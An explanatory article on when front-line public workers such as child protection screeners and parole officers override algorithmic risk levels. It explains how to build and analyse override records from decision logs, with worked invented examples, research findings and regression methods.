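# When front-line workers override algorithmic risk levels, and which cases they override

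## What it means to accept or override a risk level

An override is a recorded decision in which a front-line worker departs from the risk level that an algorithm gave a case, or from the action it recommended. Front-line workers are public employees who deal with individual cases and make or propose decisions about them, such as probation officers, child protection workers, job centre advisers and immigration officers. The algorithm, or tool, uses facts about the case to compute a risk score, a number that expresses how likely a particular bad outcome is, such as a new offence, harm to a child or a long spell without work. Fixed cut-offs then sort the score into a risk level, such as low, medium or high. The worker can accept that level or set it aside, often subject to a supervisor's approval.

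The practice predates computers. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace it to a study of 3,000 offenders that the Illinois parole board published in 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about each man, such as his age and the nature of his crime, and counted how many were favorable or unfavorable to success on parole. Three prison psychiatrists also judged the men. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed and much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

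In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child protection hotline staff have used a risk score since August 2016. They weigh it alongside their own experience when deciding whether to open an investigation, according to the county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page. Prison and probation staff in England and Wales use the Offender Assessment System (OASys), which combines a person's criminal record with answers that staff enter about matters such as drugs, housing and attitudes. They completed 9,420 assessments in one week of January 2025, according to Statewatch's *UK* report of April 2025. The Ministry of Justice was then planning to replace the system in 2026.

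New York City's child welfare agency began with a single predictive score in 2018 and now has six algorithms, according to Defector's *New York’s Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026), a sharply critical article. The agency says the algorithms only set the order in which staff review cases and make no final decisions. If a tool determines which files a worker opens first, she can disagree with it without recording an override, so override counts may miss some disagreement.

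### One hotline report, from data to decision

The following case is invented but loosely modelled on the procedure in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). A teacher phones a county hotline about two children, aged six and nine, who have come to school hungry for several weeks. The call screener, who takes the report, enters the household members and clicks a button, and the tool collects the county's data on them. Allegheny's first version collected more than 100 factors for each child, from sources that included child protection files, publicly funded drug treatment and county jail bookings. A logistic regression then weighted the factors, added them up and converted the sum into a probability.

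The nine-year-old scores 12 out of 20 and the six-year-old 17. The screener sees only the 17, because the tool displays the highest score in the household. Each score on this invented scale covers a twentieth of past children, so a 17 means that the six-year-old's estimated risk is higher than that of about 80 percent of them, not that the chance of harm is 17 in 20. The county's cut-offs put scores of 16 and above in the high level, for which the tool recommends an investigation.

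The screener could already have influenced the level by this point. If she had left the six-year-old out of the household, the score would have been 12 and the level medium, and the log would have recorded a decision not to investigate as an ordinary acceptance. This is input adjustment, in which a worker changes the answers to get the level she wants and no override is recorded. Allegheny's screeners have less room to do this because they cannot alter a score by hand and most of the tool's inputs come from databases. OASys leaves more room because staff rate things like temper control themselves.

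An analyst who sees only the final risk level cannot tell an honest mistake from a deliberate manoeuvre. Los Angeles County's child protection department, DCFS, warns its staff that the most common error with its risk assessment is completing it on the wrong household. This error often produces a low or moderate level, which leads to a suggestion to close the report.

Managers set the cut-offs between risk levels. If the county raised the threshold for the high level from 16 to 18, cases scoring 16 or 17 would drop to medium without anyone overriding the tool. A screener who kept declining to investigate cases scoring 17 would then be accepting the tool's risk level, whereas the same decision would have been an override before the change.

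Suppose the threshold stays the same, but near the end of the call the teacher mentions that the children moved in with their grandmother on Monday and have arrived fed and clean ever since. The screener proposes to close the report and put the grandmother in touch with a food programme. This would be a downward override, because she judges the case less risky than the tool's score indicates. If the score had been 5 and the teacher had described a threat to the children, sending an investigator would have been an upward override.

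Her proposal is also a discretionary override, because it rests on her own judgment. A policy override rests on a written rule for a type of case. Both kinds appear on the *SDM initial risk assessment* (2021), a form that child protection staff in South Australia use. It comes from NCCD, an American research organisation whose Structured Decision Making (SDM) tools many child protection agencies have adopted. On the form, a score of 1 or less is low risk, 2 to 4 is moderate and 5 or more is high. Four conditions, including a non-accidental injury to a child under three, make the final level high whatever the score. A worker who ticks one of these conditions is applying a rule, so her tick doesn't show what she thinks of the tool.

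The same form requires a reason and a supervisor's review for a discretionary override, and it lets workers raise the level by one step but never lower it. A log from such a form will contain no downward overrides of the level, even if staff consider many levels too high. Staff can express that disagreement only through the answers they enter or the action they take. Some agencies record the level and the action in separate fields, so a worker can leave a family at high and still close the case. This also counts as an override, because it departs from the recommended action.

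Screeners have no choice about some reports, because Pennsylvania law requires an investigation of every report in its more serious category, child protective services. Reports of neglect, truancy or parental drug use usually fall into a different category, general protective services, as the invented report does. Screeners have discretion over reports in this category, according to Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024).

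The supervisor makes the final decision. If the worker disagrees with the tool's recommendation to investigate but the supervisor sends an investigator anyway, a log that keeps only final decisions will record an acceptance and miss the worker's disagreement. Allegheny flags some high-scoring referrals for automatic investigation, but this is only a default. Neither the screener nor the supervisor has to follow it, according to a note in Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

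### Agreeing with a tool and deferring to it

Two other screeners might take the same call, without the news about the grandmother, and both send an investigator. The first decides to do so before the score appears. The second is inclined to close the report but decides to investigate after seeing the 17. Their log entries are identical, although the first agreed with the tool and the second deferred to it.

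An acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether workers deferred to the risk level or would have made the same decision without it. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that when researchers applied the Allegheny model to past referrals, they found that screeners working without it had screened out one in four of the children whose scores would have led it to recommend an investigation. The screeners had sent on the other three quarters without the model's help, so an office could accept 75 percent of such recommendations without anyone looking at the score. To measure deference, an analyst needs some record of what workers would have decided alone, such as a provisional judgment that they enter before the score appears.

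Overrides are easier to interpret than acceptances. A discretionary override shows that the worker disagreed, but the disagreement may be about the risk, the recommended action or the services available to the family.

### The broken leg

The classic argument for letting people override a tool comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who made it in his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) and in an article three years later. In his example, a formula uses a professor's age, academic field and personality to predict whether he will go to the cinema tonight, and gives a probability of 90 percent. An observer then learns that the professor has just broken his leg. No sensible person would stay with the 90 percent. The formula has no term for broken legs because they are so rare that none appeared in the cases researchers used to build it. The observer can still use the information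 with confidence, since everyone knows that a person who has just broken his leg won't go to the cinema that night.

The broken-leg example is persuasive because the fact in it is rare, absent from the formula and almost conclusive. Few facts in casework meet that standard. The children's move to their grandmother's on Monday comes fairly close, because it is not yet in the databases and bears directly on who feeds them. But it is much less conclusive than a broken leg, since they may be back with their parents in a fortnight. A screener who closes the report because the mother "sounded cooperative" has no such fact. One who raises the level because of earlier reports about the family may be counting twice a fact that the score already includes.

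In 1989, Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust warned that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, and so spoil more predictions than they correct. In an invented example, a tool is wrong in 20 of 100 cases. One worker overrides it 30 times. Ten of those overrides catch real broken legs and correct the tool's errors, but the other 20 spoil correct predictions, so the total rises to 30 errors. A second worker overrides it only five times, catching four real broken legs and spoiling one correct prediction, so the total falls to 17.

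Wider research supports the warning, though only indirectly. Grove and Meehl summarise 136 studies that compared human judgment with a formula or other mechanical rule in predicting health or behaviour. The mechanical method was clearly more accurate in 64 of them, the two were about equally accurate in another 64, and the human judges were more accurate in 8. In most of the studies the judges had all the information used in the formula and more, which gave them a chance to spot exceptions, but they rarely predicted better than the formula. These studies compared people's predictions with a formula's, however, whereas a front-line worker usually knows the score before overriding it and chooses which cases to override. Finding out whether those overrides help requires evidence from overrides themselves.

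Meehl's argument is about prediction, but front-line workers also have to manage their workload. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky argues that teachers, police officers and social workers have wide discretion because no rulebook can anticipate the situations they meet. They have too many cases and too little time, so they cope through routines, shortcuts and private priorities, and their combined decisions become the policy that citizens experience. A screener who closes a report with a high risk level because every investigator is overloaded may agree with the tool about the risk. She is rationing investigators' time, so it would be a mistake to score her override as a failed prediction.

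### Too much reliance, too little, and the selective kind

Automation bias is following a tool's output when other available information shows that the output is wrong. The psychologist Linda Skitka's work with Kathleen Mosier helped to establish the term in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on that work, describes an experiment with 80 students on a simulated flight task. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses, and they knew that the aid could be wrong but their gauges could not. The aid made six recommendations that the gauges contradicted, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of them. They also missed an average of 2.44 of six events that the aid failed to announce, against 0.18 among students without an aid. They rated the aid as less reliable than it was, so blind faith does not explain these errors. The aid was still useful,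 since students with it responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, against 84 for those without it. The students were juggling several tasks by the second, while a hotline referral in Allegheny takes 30 to 60 minutes, so the size of the effect may not carry over to casework.

Algorithm aversion is the reluctance to use an algorithm even when it forecasts better than people do. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) popularized the term with five experiments. In one, participants acted as admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done. Some first saw how a statistical model performed on 15 applicants. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a cash bonus. The model forecast better than participants in all five experiments, but people who had seen it perform, and therefore err, chose it less often than people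 who had not. In most of the experiments, this was true even of those who had seen it beat the human forecasts. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people in their own experiments preferred algorithmic to human judgment. They object that others cite the 2015 paper as if it showed a general dislike of algorithms, when it concerns the effect of seeing an algorithm err. Participants in the 2015 experiments also had to choose either the model's forecasts or their own for every case, whereas workers decide case by case. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) reports that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. A limited right to override may therefore make staff more willing to use a tool.

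Selective adherence means following a tool mainly when it agrees with what the worker already believes. The term comes from experiments in which participants read a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about that teacher. Participants showed no general automation bias, but they were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. A further experiment with Dutch civil servants did not find this pattern. It took place soon after a national scandal over discriminatory fraud checks on childcare benefits, which may have made the participants more cautious. In *Just like I thought*, an experiment with a mock predictive policing system, Dutch police officers similarly trusted and followed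 recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations of the recommendations had no effect on their trust. Officers like these will catch some of a tool's mistakes, but the tool will seldom correct theirs. In a decision log, selective adherence would appear as staff accepting a high risk level more often for families they already distrust, and overriding the same level downward more often for other families.

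## Building a usable record of overrides from decision logs

An analysis of overrides starts from a table with one row for each decision that a worker could have made either way. Building that table usually means dropping records. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) built one from Allegheny County's hotline referrals. They first dropped the 7.5 percent of referrals after the tool's launch for which screeners saw no score. They then removed 19 percent because the law required an investigation. Had these stayed in, every compulsory investigation of a low-scoring child would have counted as an upward override. Finally, they removed 19 percent of what remained because the family was already under investigation and the screener had nothing to decide. The three cuts removed roughly two in five referrals.

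The remaining 11,802 referrals contained 27,575 records, because the county keeps one for each child. A screener decides once per referral, so an analyst who counted records would count a decision about a family with five children five times.

### The fields an analysis needs

| Field | Why the analyst needs it |
|---|---|
| Score and level as displayed | Workers can only accept or override what they saw |
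| Time of display | Separates decisions that came before the score from those that came after it |
| Answers entered, with every later edit | Gives the only direct trace of input adjustment |
| First and final decision, each with its time | Separates the worker's view from the supervisor's |
| Worker and supervisor, as stable codes | Shows whether a few people account for most overrides |
| Stated reason, as a category and in free text | Separates policy overrides from discretionary ones |
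| Tool version and cut-offs in force | The same case can get a different level under a new version |
| Later outcome, its date, and whether anyone could have observed it | Allows a check on whether overrides helped |

If displayed scores are missing from the log, scores recalculated from the current database may not match what the worker saw. In Allegheny, the recorded roles of the adults in a case could change after the call, for example when a different person became the alleged perpetrator, and for a time a technical fault also distorted the displayed scores. If a worker saw a low score and closed the report, the worker accepted the score, but a high recalculated score would make that decision look like an override.

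The log must identify each worker by a code that stays the same over time. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers screen reports of maltreatment with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20. The researchers could tell speakers apart within a meeting by details such as clothing, but they could not follow anyone from one meeting to the next, so they could not tell whether a habit belonged to the whole office or to two or three people.

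An empty outcome field can mean either that nothing happened to the child or that nobody checked, and the log should record the two cases differently.

### A table of initial and final levels

Once the rows are settled, the first step is a table comparing the tool's risk level with the final one. The figures here are invented and describe an agency with 1,000 cases.

| Tool's level | Final low | Final medium | Final high | Total |
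|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 450 | 40 | 10 | 500 |
| Medium | 10 | 310 | 30 | 350 |
| High | 0 | 15 | 135 | 150 |
| Total | 460 | 365 | 175 | 1,000 |

Workers accepted the level in the 895 cases on the diagonal. The other 105 are overrides, so the overall override rate is 10.5 percent.

The upward and downward rates need different denominators because staff can't raise a high case or lower a low one. Staff raised 40 + 10 + 30 = 80 of the 850 cases that started at low or medium, a rate of 9.4 percent. They lowered 10 + 15 = 25 of the 500 that started at medium or high, a rate of 5 percent. The upward rate is therefore less than twice the downward rate, but dividing both counts by all 1,000 cases would make upward overrides look more than three times as common.

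Row by row, staff raised 10 percent of the low cases and lowered 10 percent of the high ones. The imbalance comes from the medium level, where they raised 30 cases and lowered only 10. The column totals hide most of these moves. They show the high level growing from 150 cases to 175, but not that 40 cases moved into it and 15 moved out.

Policy overrides belong in a separate copy of the table. If the agency's form, like the South Australian one, doesn't let staff lower a level, the analyst should report the downward rate as "not permitted" rather than zero.

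### Scores that came late or not at all

In Douglas County, managers told the teams to open the score only after they had discussed a report and reached a first assessment, and then to consider it in the final decision. This suits research if the log keeps both the first assessment and the final decision. But the tool ran once a day, at the close of business, and did not go back to reports that had arrived in the meantime, so some reports received after 5 pm had no score. Team members guessed what it would have been. An analyst who calculated those scores afterwards would wrongly count overrides of scores that nobody had seen. Counting missing scores by hour and weekday usually reveals such gaps.

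To find scores that came too late, the analyst compares the time of display with the time of the first decision. Suppose that in 200 of the 1,000 invented cases the worker decided before the score appeared, and that these include 60 of the 105 apparent overrides. Those 60 are disagreements rather than overrides, because the worker had not yet seen the score. The real override rate is therefore 45 of 800, or 5.6 percent. In the 200 early decisions, where the score had no influence, workers and the tool disagreed 30 percent of the time. If the two groups of cases were otherwise alike, the gap between 30 and 5.6 percent would roughly measure how much workers defer to the score. But the groups may well differ, since workers tend to decide fastest when a case is obvious or urgent.

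The time stamps need checking because many workers decide on the phone and type up the decision later. The recorded time may be when they typed it.

### Answers changed to get a level

To find input adjustment, the analyst has to look at the answers. Saxena and Guha (2023) describe the practice in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, drawing on two years of fieldwork at a child welfare agency in Wisconsin. Caseworkers there rate foster children on the 104-item Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths assessment. An algorithm uses the ratings to recommend mental health services and a level of foster care from 1 to 5, and to set the foster parents' payment.

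Staff exaggerated children's needs to get foster parents more money, sometimes because the foster parents pressed for it and sometimes to spare a child another move. When residential centres were full, staff changed ratings to fit an available placement. One child became severely ill every holiday season, and a foster parent had to stop work to provide care. The assessment covers only the previous 30 days, so, one staff member explained, "we edit scores in anticipation for these upcoming needs". Newer caseworkers learned from experienced ones how to change scores without attracting attention.

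Caseworkers at this agency generally fill in the assessment on paper while talking to the foster parents, then enter it into the computer back at the office. The system has no record of ratings that change in between. Where staff answer on screen, the edit history is the best evidence. The analyst identifies answers that changed in the last few minutes before submission, particularly after the worker had seen a provisional level, and recalculates the level from the original answers. Honest corrections will move some cases above a cut-off and others below it. If 60 late edits move a case into the high level and only 5 move one out, someone should read those files. The imbalance doesn't prove manipulation, since information that arrives late in an investigation may mostly point to higher risk.

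Without an edit history, the distribution of scores can still give staff away. Suppose the tool behind the 1,000 cases is a questionnaire on which 2 to 4 points mean medium and 5 or more mean high, with these results:

| Score | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 200 | 100 | 50 | 80 | 40 | 30 |

The number of cases at each score falls steadily up to 4 and then jumps at 5, where the high level begins. A smooth decline would have put about 75 cases at 4 and 55 at 5, so it looks as if staff changed answers to add a point for about 25 families. If so, the original answers would have placed 375 cases at medium and 125 at high. Assuming nobody later lowered any of the 25, the upward override rate is 105 of 875, or 12 percent instead of 9.4.

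Some questionnaires produce jumps in the number of cases at certain scores even when staff don't influence the scoring, for instance because a very common answer carries two points. A change in the cut-off is the best test of whether this explains a jump. If the agency once moved the start of the high level from 5 to 6 and the cluster of cases moved with it, the scoring rules can't be the explanation.

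### Missing assessments, new versions and overwritten decisions

Social workers in Los Angeles County completed only 76 percent of required risk assessments on time in the 2017–18 financial year and never completed another 8 percent, according to the California State Auditor's *Los Angeles County Department of Children and Family Services* (2019). They also never completed 10 percent of safety assessments, which deal with immediate danger. A file of completed assessments omits these cases, so the analyst has to start from the list of all referrals and attach the assessments to it.

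The gaps would matter less if they were random. Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, explain why scores were missing at an agency in the American Midwest. Some parents refused to take part, and others were in hospital, in prison or impossible to find. In other cases the caseworker thought the family's needs were too low to justify an assessment, or used scores already on file from a recent referral. So some of the hardest cases were missing along with some of the easiest. The researchers matched scores to caseworkers' notes for 277 families by family number, but only 133 had complete scores on both of the agency's assessments, so an analysis limited to complete records would have left out more than half of the families. An analyst can get some idea of how unrepresentative the complete records are by comparing families with and without scores,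 using facts that the agency holds for everyone, such as the children's ages and earlier referrals.

A new version of the tool can change the override rate by itself, just as a changed cut-off can. Douglas County has updated its tool since the researchers recorded the meetings, and its teams moved to virtual meetings during the pandemic. Between 2020 and 2025 the county also cut its rate of sending reports for investigation by 8 to 10 percent, as it tried to correct the over-reporting of families of colour. Pooling those years would mix the effects of these three changes. A weekly plot of the override rate and of the share of cases at each level will often show a sudden step at the date of an update. If the old version still runs, the analyst can run the same cases through both versions and count how many change level.

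One problem with supervisors' approvals is that they may come too late to be useful. The California State Auditor examined 30 risk assessments in Los Angeles and found that supervisors had approved 12 of them after the investigation closed. A ticked approval box would make it look as if someone had checked the risk level in time, and only the approval date shows otherwise.

The other problem is that the log may replace the worker's first decision with the supervisor's. In the invented agency, workers might have proposed 140 overrides and supervisors might have refused 35. The log would contain only the remaining 105, so the analyst would report an override rate of 10.5 percent, although workers had disagreed with the tool in 14 percent of cases. The log would probably miss the most disagreements where approval is compulsory. In Allegheny in 2016 and 2017, screeners needed a supervisor's approval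 to close a referral if its score for the risk of removal from home was 18 or more, so refusals would have affected the cases in which an override matters most.

If the first and final decisions match in every row of a log, the original first decisions have almost certainly been lost. Another sign is that the supervisor is listed as the last person to edit the decision. The system's audit trail or old backups may still hold the original entries. If they don't, the analyst can only report a rate of approved overrides and should call it that.

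### Coding the reasons

Drop-down reasons are quick to count, but staff choose them in a hurry and may pick the wrong one, as officers in US federal probation did with some of their overrides. Free text contains more information but takes more work to analyze. The usual method is to read a sample of reasons, draft a short list of codes with a definition and an example for each, and have two people apply the codes separately before they discuss their differences. Eiermann and colleagues took a similar approach to their transcripts, carrying out the whole qualitative analysis twice, independently, and using written memos to settle disagreements. Their codes for caseworkers' objections to a score distinguished complaints that the tool gave too much weight to the past, gave too much weight to particular risk factors, or lacked information about the family's situation.

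One code for override reasons should mark whether the worker disputes the risk, the recommended action or the services on offer. Another should mark whether the worker cited a fact the tool did not have, because Meehl's broken-leg argument supports that kind of reason.

The percentage of reasons on which two coders agree overstates their reliability, because they would agree on some by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two coders read 200 reasons and decide whether each one cites a fact the tool lacked. Both answer yes to 80 and no to 90, so they agree on 170, or 85 percent. The first coder said yes to 50 percent of the reasons and the second to 45 percent. By chance, they would both say yes 0.50 × 0.45 of the time and both say no 0.50 × 0.55 of the time, which adds up to 50 percent. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance,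 (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. On a common rule of thumb that is good but not excellent, and the 30 disputed reasons will show which definition needs rewriting.

Good agreement between coders does not show that the reasons are true. An analyst can check some reasons against the case file and others against the data the tool uses. If a worker cites an injury to a child under three, the date of birth in the file should confirm the child's age. Caseworkers in Douglas County expected parents' criminal records to raise a score, but their tool did not use those records. A worker who writes a reason after seeing the score may also be justifying a decision she had already made on other grounds.

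### Scores and case notes in Washington State

Researchers can also check the answers against case notes. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena, Repaci and colleagues, 2022) compared the two for 2,000 child protection cases from Washington State. Caseworkers had scored each family on the Washington Assessment of Risk Model (WARM), a form that more than 30 American states have adopted, and had written notes about the family. An earlier research project had coded the notes numerically. For physical abuse to the head, face or neck, for example, a 1 meant no marks, a 4 meant emergency or other medical treatment, and a 6 meant permanent disability or death.

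WARM rates risk from 0 to 5. In Washington, a rating of 3 or more led to a full investigation with a face-to-face interview, while a lower rating led to a limited check that did not require anyone to see the child. The researchers compared the risk factors that appeared in both sources and measured two kinds of mismatch. The first is the share of cases with a risk in the notes that WARM rated as "no risk". The second is the share of cases with no risk in the notes that WARM rated 3 or higher.

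| Risk factor | Risk in notes, none in WARM | No risk in notes, 3 or higher in WARM |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe home environment | 31.5% | 2.7% |
| Economic stress or hardship | 27.2% | not given |
| No basic resources | 22.6% | 3.7% |
| Negative emotional condition of child | 17.8% | 8.4% |
| Caregiver doesn't recognise problem | 13.1% | 11.3% |
| Child unable to protect himself or herself | 2.3% | 45.4% |

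Caseworkers often described poverty or problems with the home in the notes but left them out of the score. For the child's ability to protect himself or herself, they often did the reverse, scoring a problem that the notes did not describe. The first column probably understates the mismatch because it counts only ratings of "no risk". A family whose notes described a serious danger but who got a 1 or a 2 on WARM would not appear in it, even though that rating also led to the limited check.

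These percentages don't measure WARM's accuracy, as Saxena and colleagues stress, because the same caseworker produced both records. She might correctly rate a case high because sexual abuse had occurred, then correctly write that the child was in no further danger because the mother had thrown the abuser out. Other mismatches may come from notes she wrote weeks later, or from a form with no suitable box. The comparison also can't identify input adjustment, although a cluster of mismatches just above a cut-off would be a good place to look for it.

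A check by someone other than the caseworker is stronger evidence of error. The California auditor's staff compared the 30 Los Angeles risk assessments with the files and found 12 inaccurate, mostly because social workers had left out information they had, such as earlier domestic violence. Thirty is a small sample, but an analyst in any agency can repeat the check on a few dozen cases in a week or two.

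### When the tool writes a summary

All these methods assume that the tool produces a level for the worker to accept or reject, but some newer tools don't produce one. The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) decides who may not work with children or vulnerable adults in the UK, and its caseworkers now receive an AI-written summary of the evidence in referrals from employers and others. The official transparency record, *Barring Referral AI Summary Tool*, came out in October 2026. Illingworth (2026) quotes it at length in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*.

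The tool extracts key information from the documents and links each point to its source. The summary is attached automatically when a caseworker first opens the case. About 16 people do this first review, or triage, for roughly 1,200 cases a month, or about 75 each. According to the record, they still review the evidence themselves and make every decision.

The DBS sends a case on to the next stage, gathering and assessing information, if it meets the criteria for the initial assessment. The tool's summary doesn't recommend whether a case should go on, so a caseworker who stops one has neither followed nor overridden the tool. A log of this process could therefore record the summary, the time it appeared and the decision without containing any overrides. The recorded decision also would not show whether the caseworker read all the documents and ignored the summary, or read only the summary.

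Omissions are harder still to detect. The DBS lists omissions and undue reliance on the summaries among the tool's risks, and its safeguards include training, mandatory review of the source material and sample checks. Automated checks also test whether the summary's statements follow from the passages the software retrieved, but Illingworth objects that they don't test whether those were the right passages. A summary that left out the one page describing an assault could pass, and the log would show an ordinary decision to take no further action.

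Logging which source documents a caseworker opened, and for how long, would at least show whether she could have noticed a missing page. To find the errors themselves, someone has to compare the summaries with the files. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, checked 203 AI summaries of asylum interviews this way and 45 of them (22 percent) failed. To measure how summaries affect decisions, an agency would also have to give caseworkers a random sample of cases without summaries and compare their decisions with those made with summaries.

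## Estimating which case features predict an override

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether hotline screeners are more likely to raise the risk level when the caller reports an injury. She takes 500 cases that started below the high level, so screeners could have raised any of them. She sorts the cases by whether the caller reported an injury and whether the score was close to the next cut-off.

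| Score | Injury reported | Cases | Raised | Rate | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near cut-off | Yes | 80 | 24 | 30% | 24/56 = 0.43 |
| Near cut-off | No | 120 | 24 | 20% | 24/96 = 0.25 |
| Far from it | Yes | 20 | 1 | 5% | 1/19 = 0.053 |
| Far from it | No | 280 | 7 | 2.5% | 7/273 = 0.026 |
| All | Yes | 100 | 25 | 25% | 25/75 = 0.33 |
| All | No | 400 | 31 | 7.75% | 31/369 = 0.084 |

Staff raised 25 percent of the cases with an injury and 7.75 percent of those without, a difference of 17.25 percentage points. Most of this difference arises because 80 percent of the injury cases scored near the cut-off, compared with 30 percent of the others, and staff raise a far larger share of cases near the cut-off whatever the caller reports. The difference between injury and non-injury cases is 10 points among those near the cut-off and 2.5 points among those far from it. Weighting these differences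 by the 200 near and 300 far cases gives an average of 5.5 points, less than a third of the unadjusted difference.

The last column gives the odds of an override, which are the number of cases staff raised divided by the number they left alone. The odds ratio is the odds with an injury divided by the odds without one. It is 1.71 near the cut-off, 2.05 far from it and 3.97 for all the cases together. A regression that adjusts for distance from the cut-off combines the first two ratios into about 1.74, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.9 to 3.3. Because that interval includes 1, these 500 cases are compatible with no link between injuries and overrides. Without the adjustment, the link would have looked conclusive, because the interval around 3.97 is about 2.2 to 7.1.

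### The model in symbols

Logistic regression makes the same kind of comparison when there are too many features for a table. The basic model is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β₁s + β₂d + γx + u

- **p** is the probability that the worker overrides the level in a given case, so the left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds.
- **α** is the log-odds for an average worker when all the other terms are zero.
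- **s** is the risk score, and **β₁** is the change in the log-odds for each extra point.
- **d** is the distance in points to the cut-off that the override would cross, and **β₂** is the change for each point of distance.
- **x** is 1 if the caller reported an injury and 0 if not, and **γ** is the change in the log-odds that goes with an injury. Every further feature adds a term of the same form.
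- **u** is the effect of the worker or office, positive for those who override more than average on similar cases.

Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio. In the example, γ is about 0.55, and e to that power is 1.74. The odds of an override are 0.25 for a near case without an injury. An injury multiplies them by 1.74 to give 0.435, a probability of about 30 percent. If the case goes to a worker whose u is 0.7, the odds roughly double and the probability rises to about 47 percent.

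If a tool has a single cut-off, the model cannot separate the effect of a low score from the effect of a long distance to the cut-off. With a cut-off at 16, for example, every case scoring 13 is three points below it. On the South Australian form, new levels begin at 2 and 5, so scores of 1 and 4 are both one point short of the next level, and the model can separate the two effects. With a single cut-off, the analyst can group the scores instead, as the table does.

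### Why upward and downward overrides need separate models

A feature that makes one kind of override more likely often makes the other less likely, and a single model adds the two effects together. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) gives an example from homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers placed households in either an emergency shelter or transitional housing, which is scarcer and more intensive. The caseworkers had no scoring tool, so the researchers inferred the usual placement rule from past decisions and counted departures from it as overrides.

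For each household that had left a shelter in the previous week, the odds of moving someone down from transitional housing to a shelter were 2.6 percent higher, and the odds of moving someone up were 2.9 percent lower. In a model of all overrides together, these effects almost cancelled out (odds ratio 0.995), so an analyst who ran only that model would have concluded that available shelter beds made no difference.

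These percentages look small because they refer to a single departure. The weekly number of departures had a standard deviation of 5.7, and a change of that size was associated with 16 percent higher odds of moving a household down.

Each model should include only cases in which the override it predicts was possible, like the denominators of the upward and downward rates. Pokharel and colleagues estimated upgrades only among households that the usual rule would have sent to a shelter.

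### Reading a predictor

Some features, such as earlier reports about a family, may already be part of the score. A worker who agreed with the tool's weighting would have no reason to react to those reports again, so the coefficient on earlier reports would be close to zero once the model includes the score. A positive coefficient in the model of upward overrides suggests that staff give earlier reports more weight than the tool does. Staff may be counting the reports twice, or the tool may give them too little weight, and only data on later outcomes can help show which. The coefficient may also be an artefact of a model that assumes a straight-line relationship between score and override rate when the rate jumps near the cut-offs. Giving each score its own term removes that problem if there are enough cases.

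When case features overlap, a simple comparison can point to the wrong one as the reason for an override. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examines parole officers in Georgia, whose tool scores parolees from 1 to 10 and recommends standard, high or specialised supervision. Among 8,352 parolees with scores next to a cut-off, those whom officers moved to stricter supervision had an average of 1.32 earlier arrests for violence, against 0.92 among those for whom officers followed the tool. In the regression, however, convictions for violence predicted a stricter level, while arrests for violence did not clearly do so. The officers may therefore have been responding to convictions, which are not among the inputs the paper lists, rather than counting arrests that the tool had already counted.

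When the tool omits a feature that predicts overrides, workers are probably using something it doesn't take into account. This could be a rare fact that overturns the prediction (Meehl's "broken leg"), a prejudice or a different aim. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that age, marital status, employment and race all predicted departures from algorithmic advice in a study of sentencing. That study, Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), treats the systematic departures as a sign that judges had objectives other than the tool's.

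A predictor may also be a proxy for something the worker noticed but nobody recorded. In St. Louis, the odds of departing from the usual rule were 24 percent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. Pokharel and colleagues suggest that households who have waited through the weekend may arrive in worse shape than the usual weekday case, so the day itself is unlikely to be the reason. Similarly, a reported injury may be a proxy for a frightened voice in the background of the call. Researchers can address this by going back to the case files. *Man and machine* describes researchers who collected further details from case reports, such as homelessness, aggravating circumstances and the pretrial officer's recommendation, to try to explain why some judges did better than an algorithm.

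The analyst should use only features that staff recorded before the screener decided whether to override the risk level. A screener who has already decided to raise the level may ask more questions about injuries, so the decision to override may be the reason an injury was recorded.

### Decision trees and the homelessness studies

A decision tree finds combinations of features by splitting the cases repeatedly. At each step the algorithm tries every feature and every dividing point, and keeps the split that leaves the groups least mixed. A common measure of mixture is the Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is now the share of overrides in a group. It is zero if staff overrode every case in the group or none. For the 500 invented cases it is 0.199. Splitting them by distance reduces the groups' average impurity to 0.177, compared with 0.189 for injury, so the tree starts with distance. It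 then splits each group separately, and might divide the near cases by injury and the far ones by the child's age.

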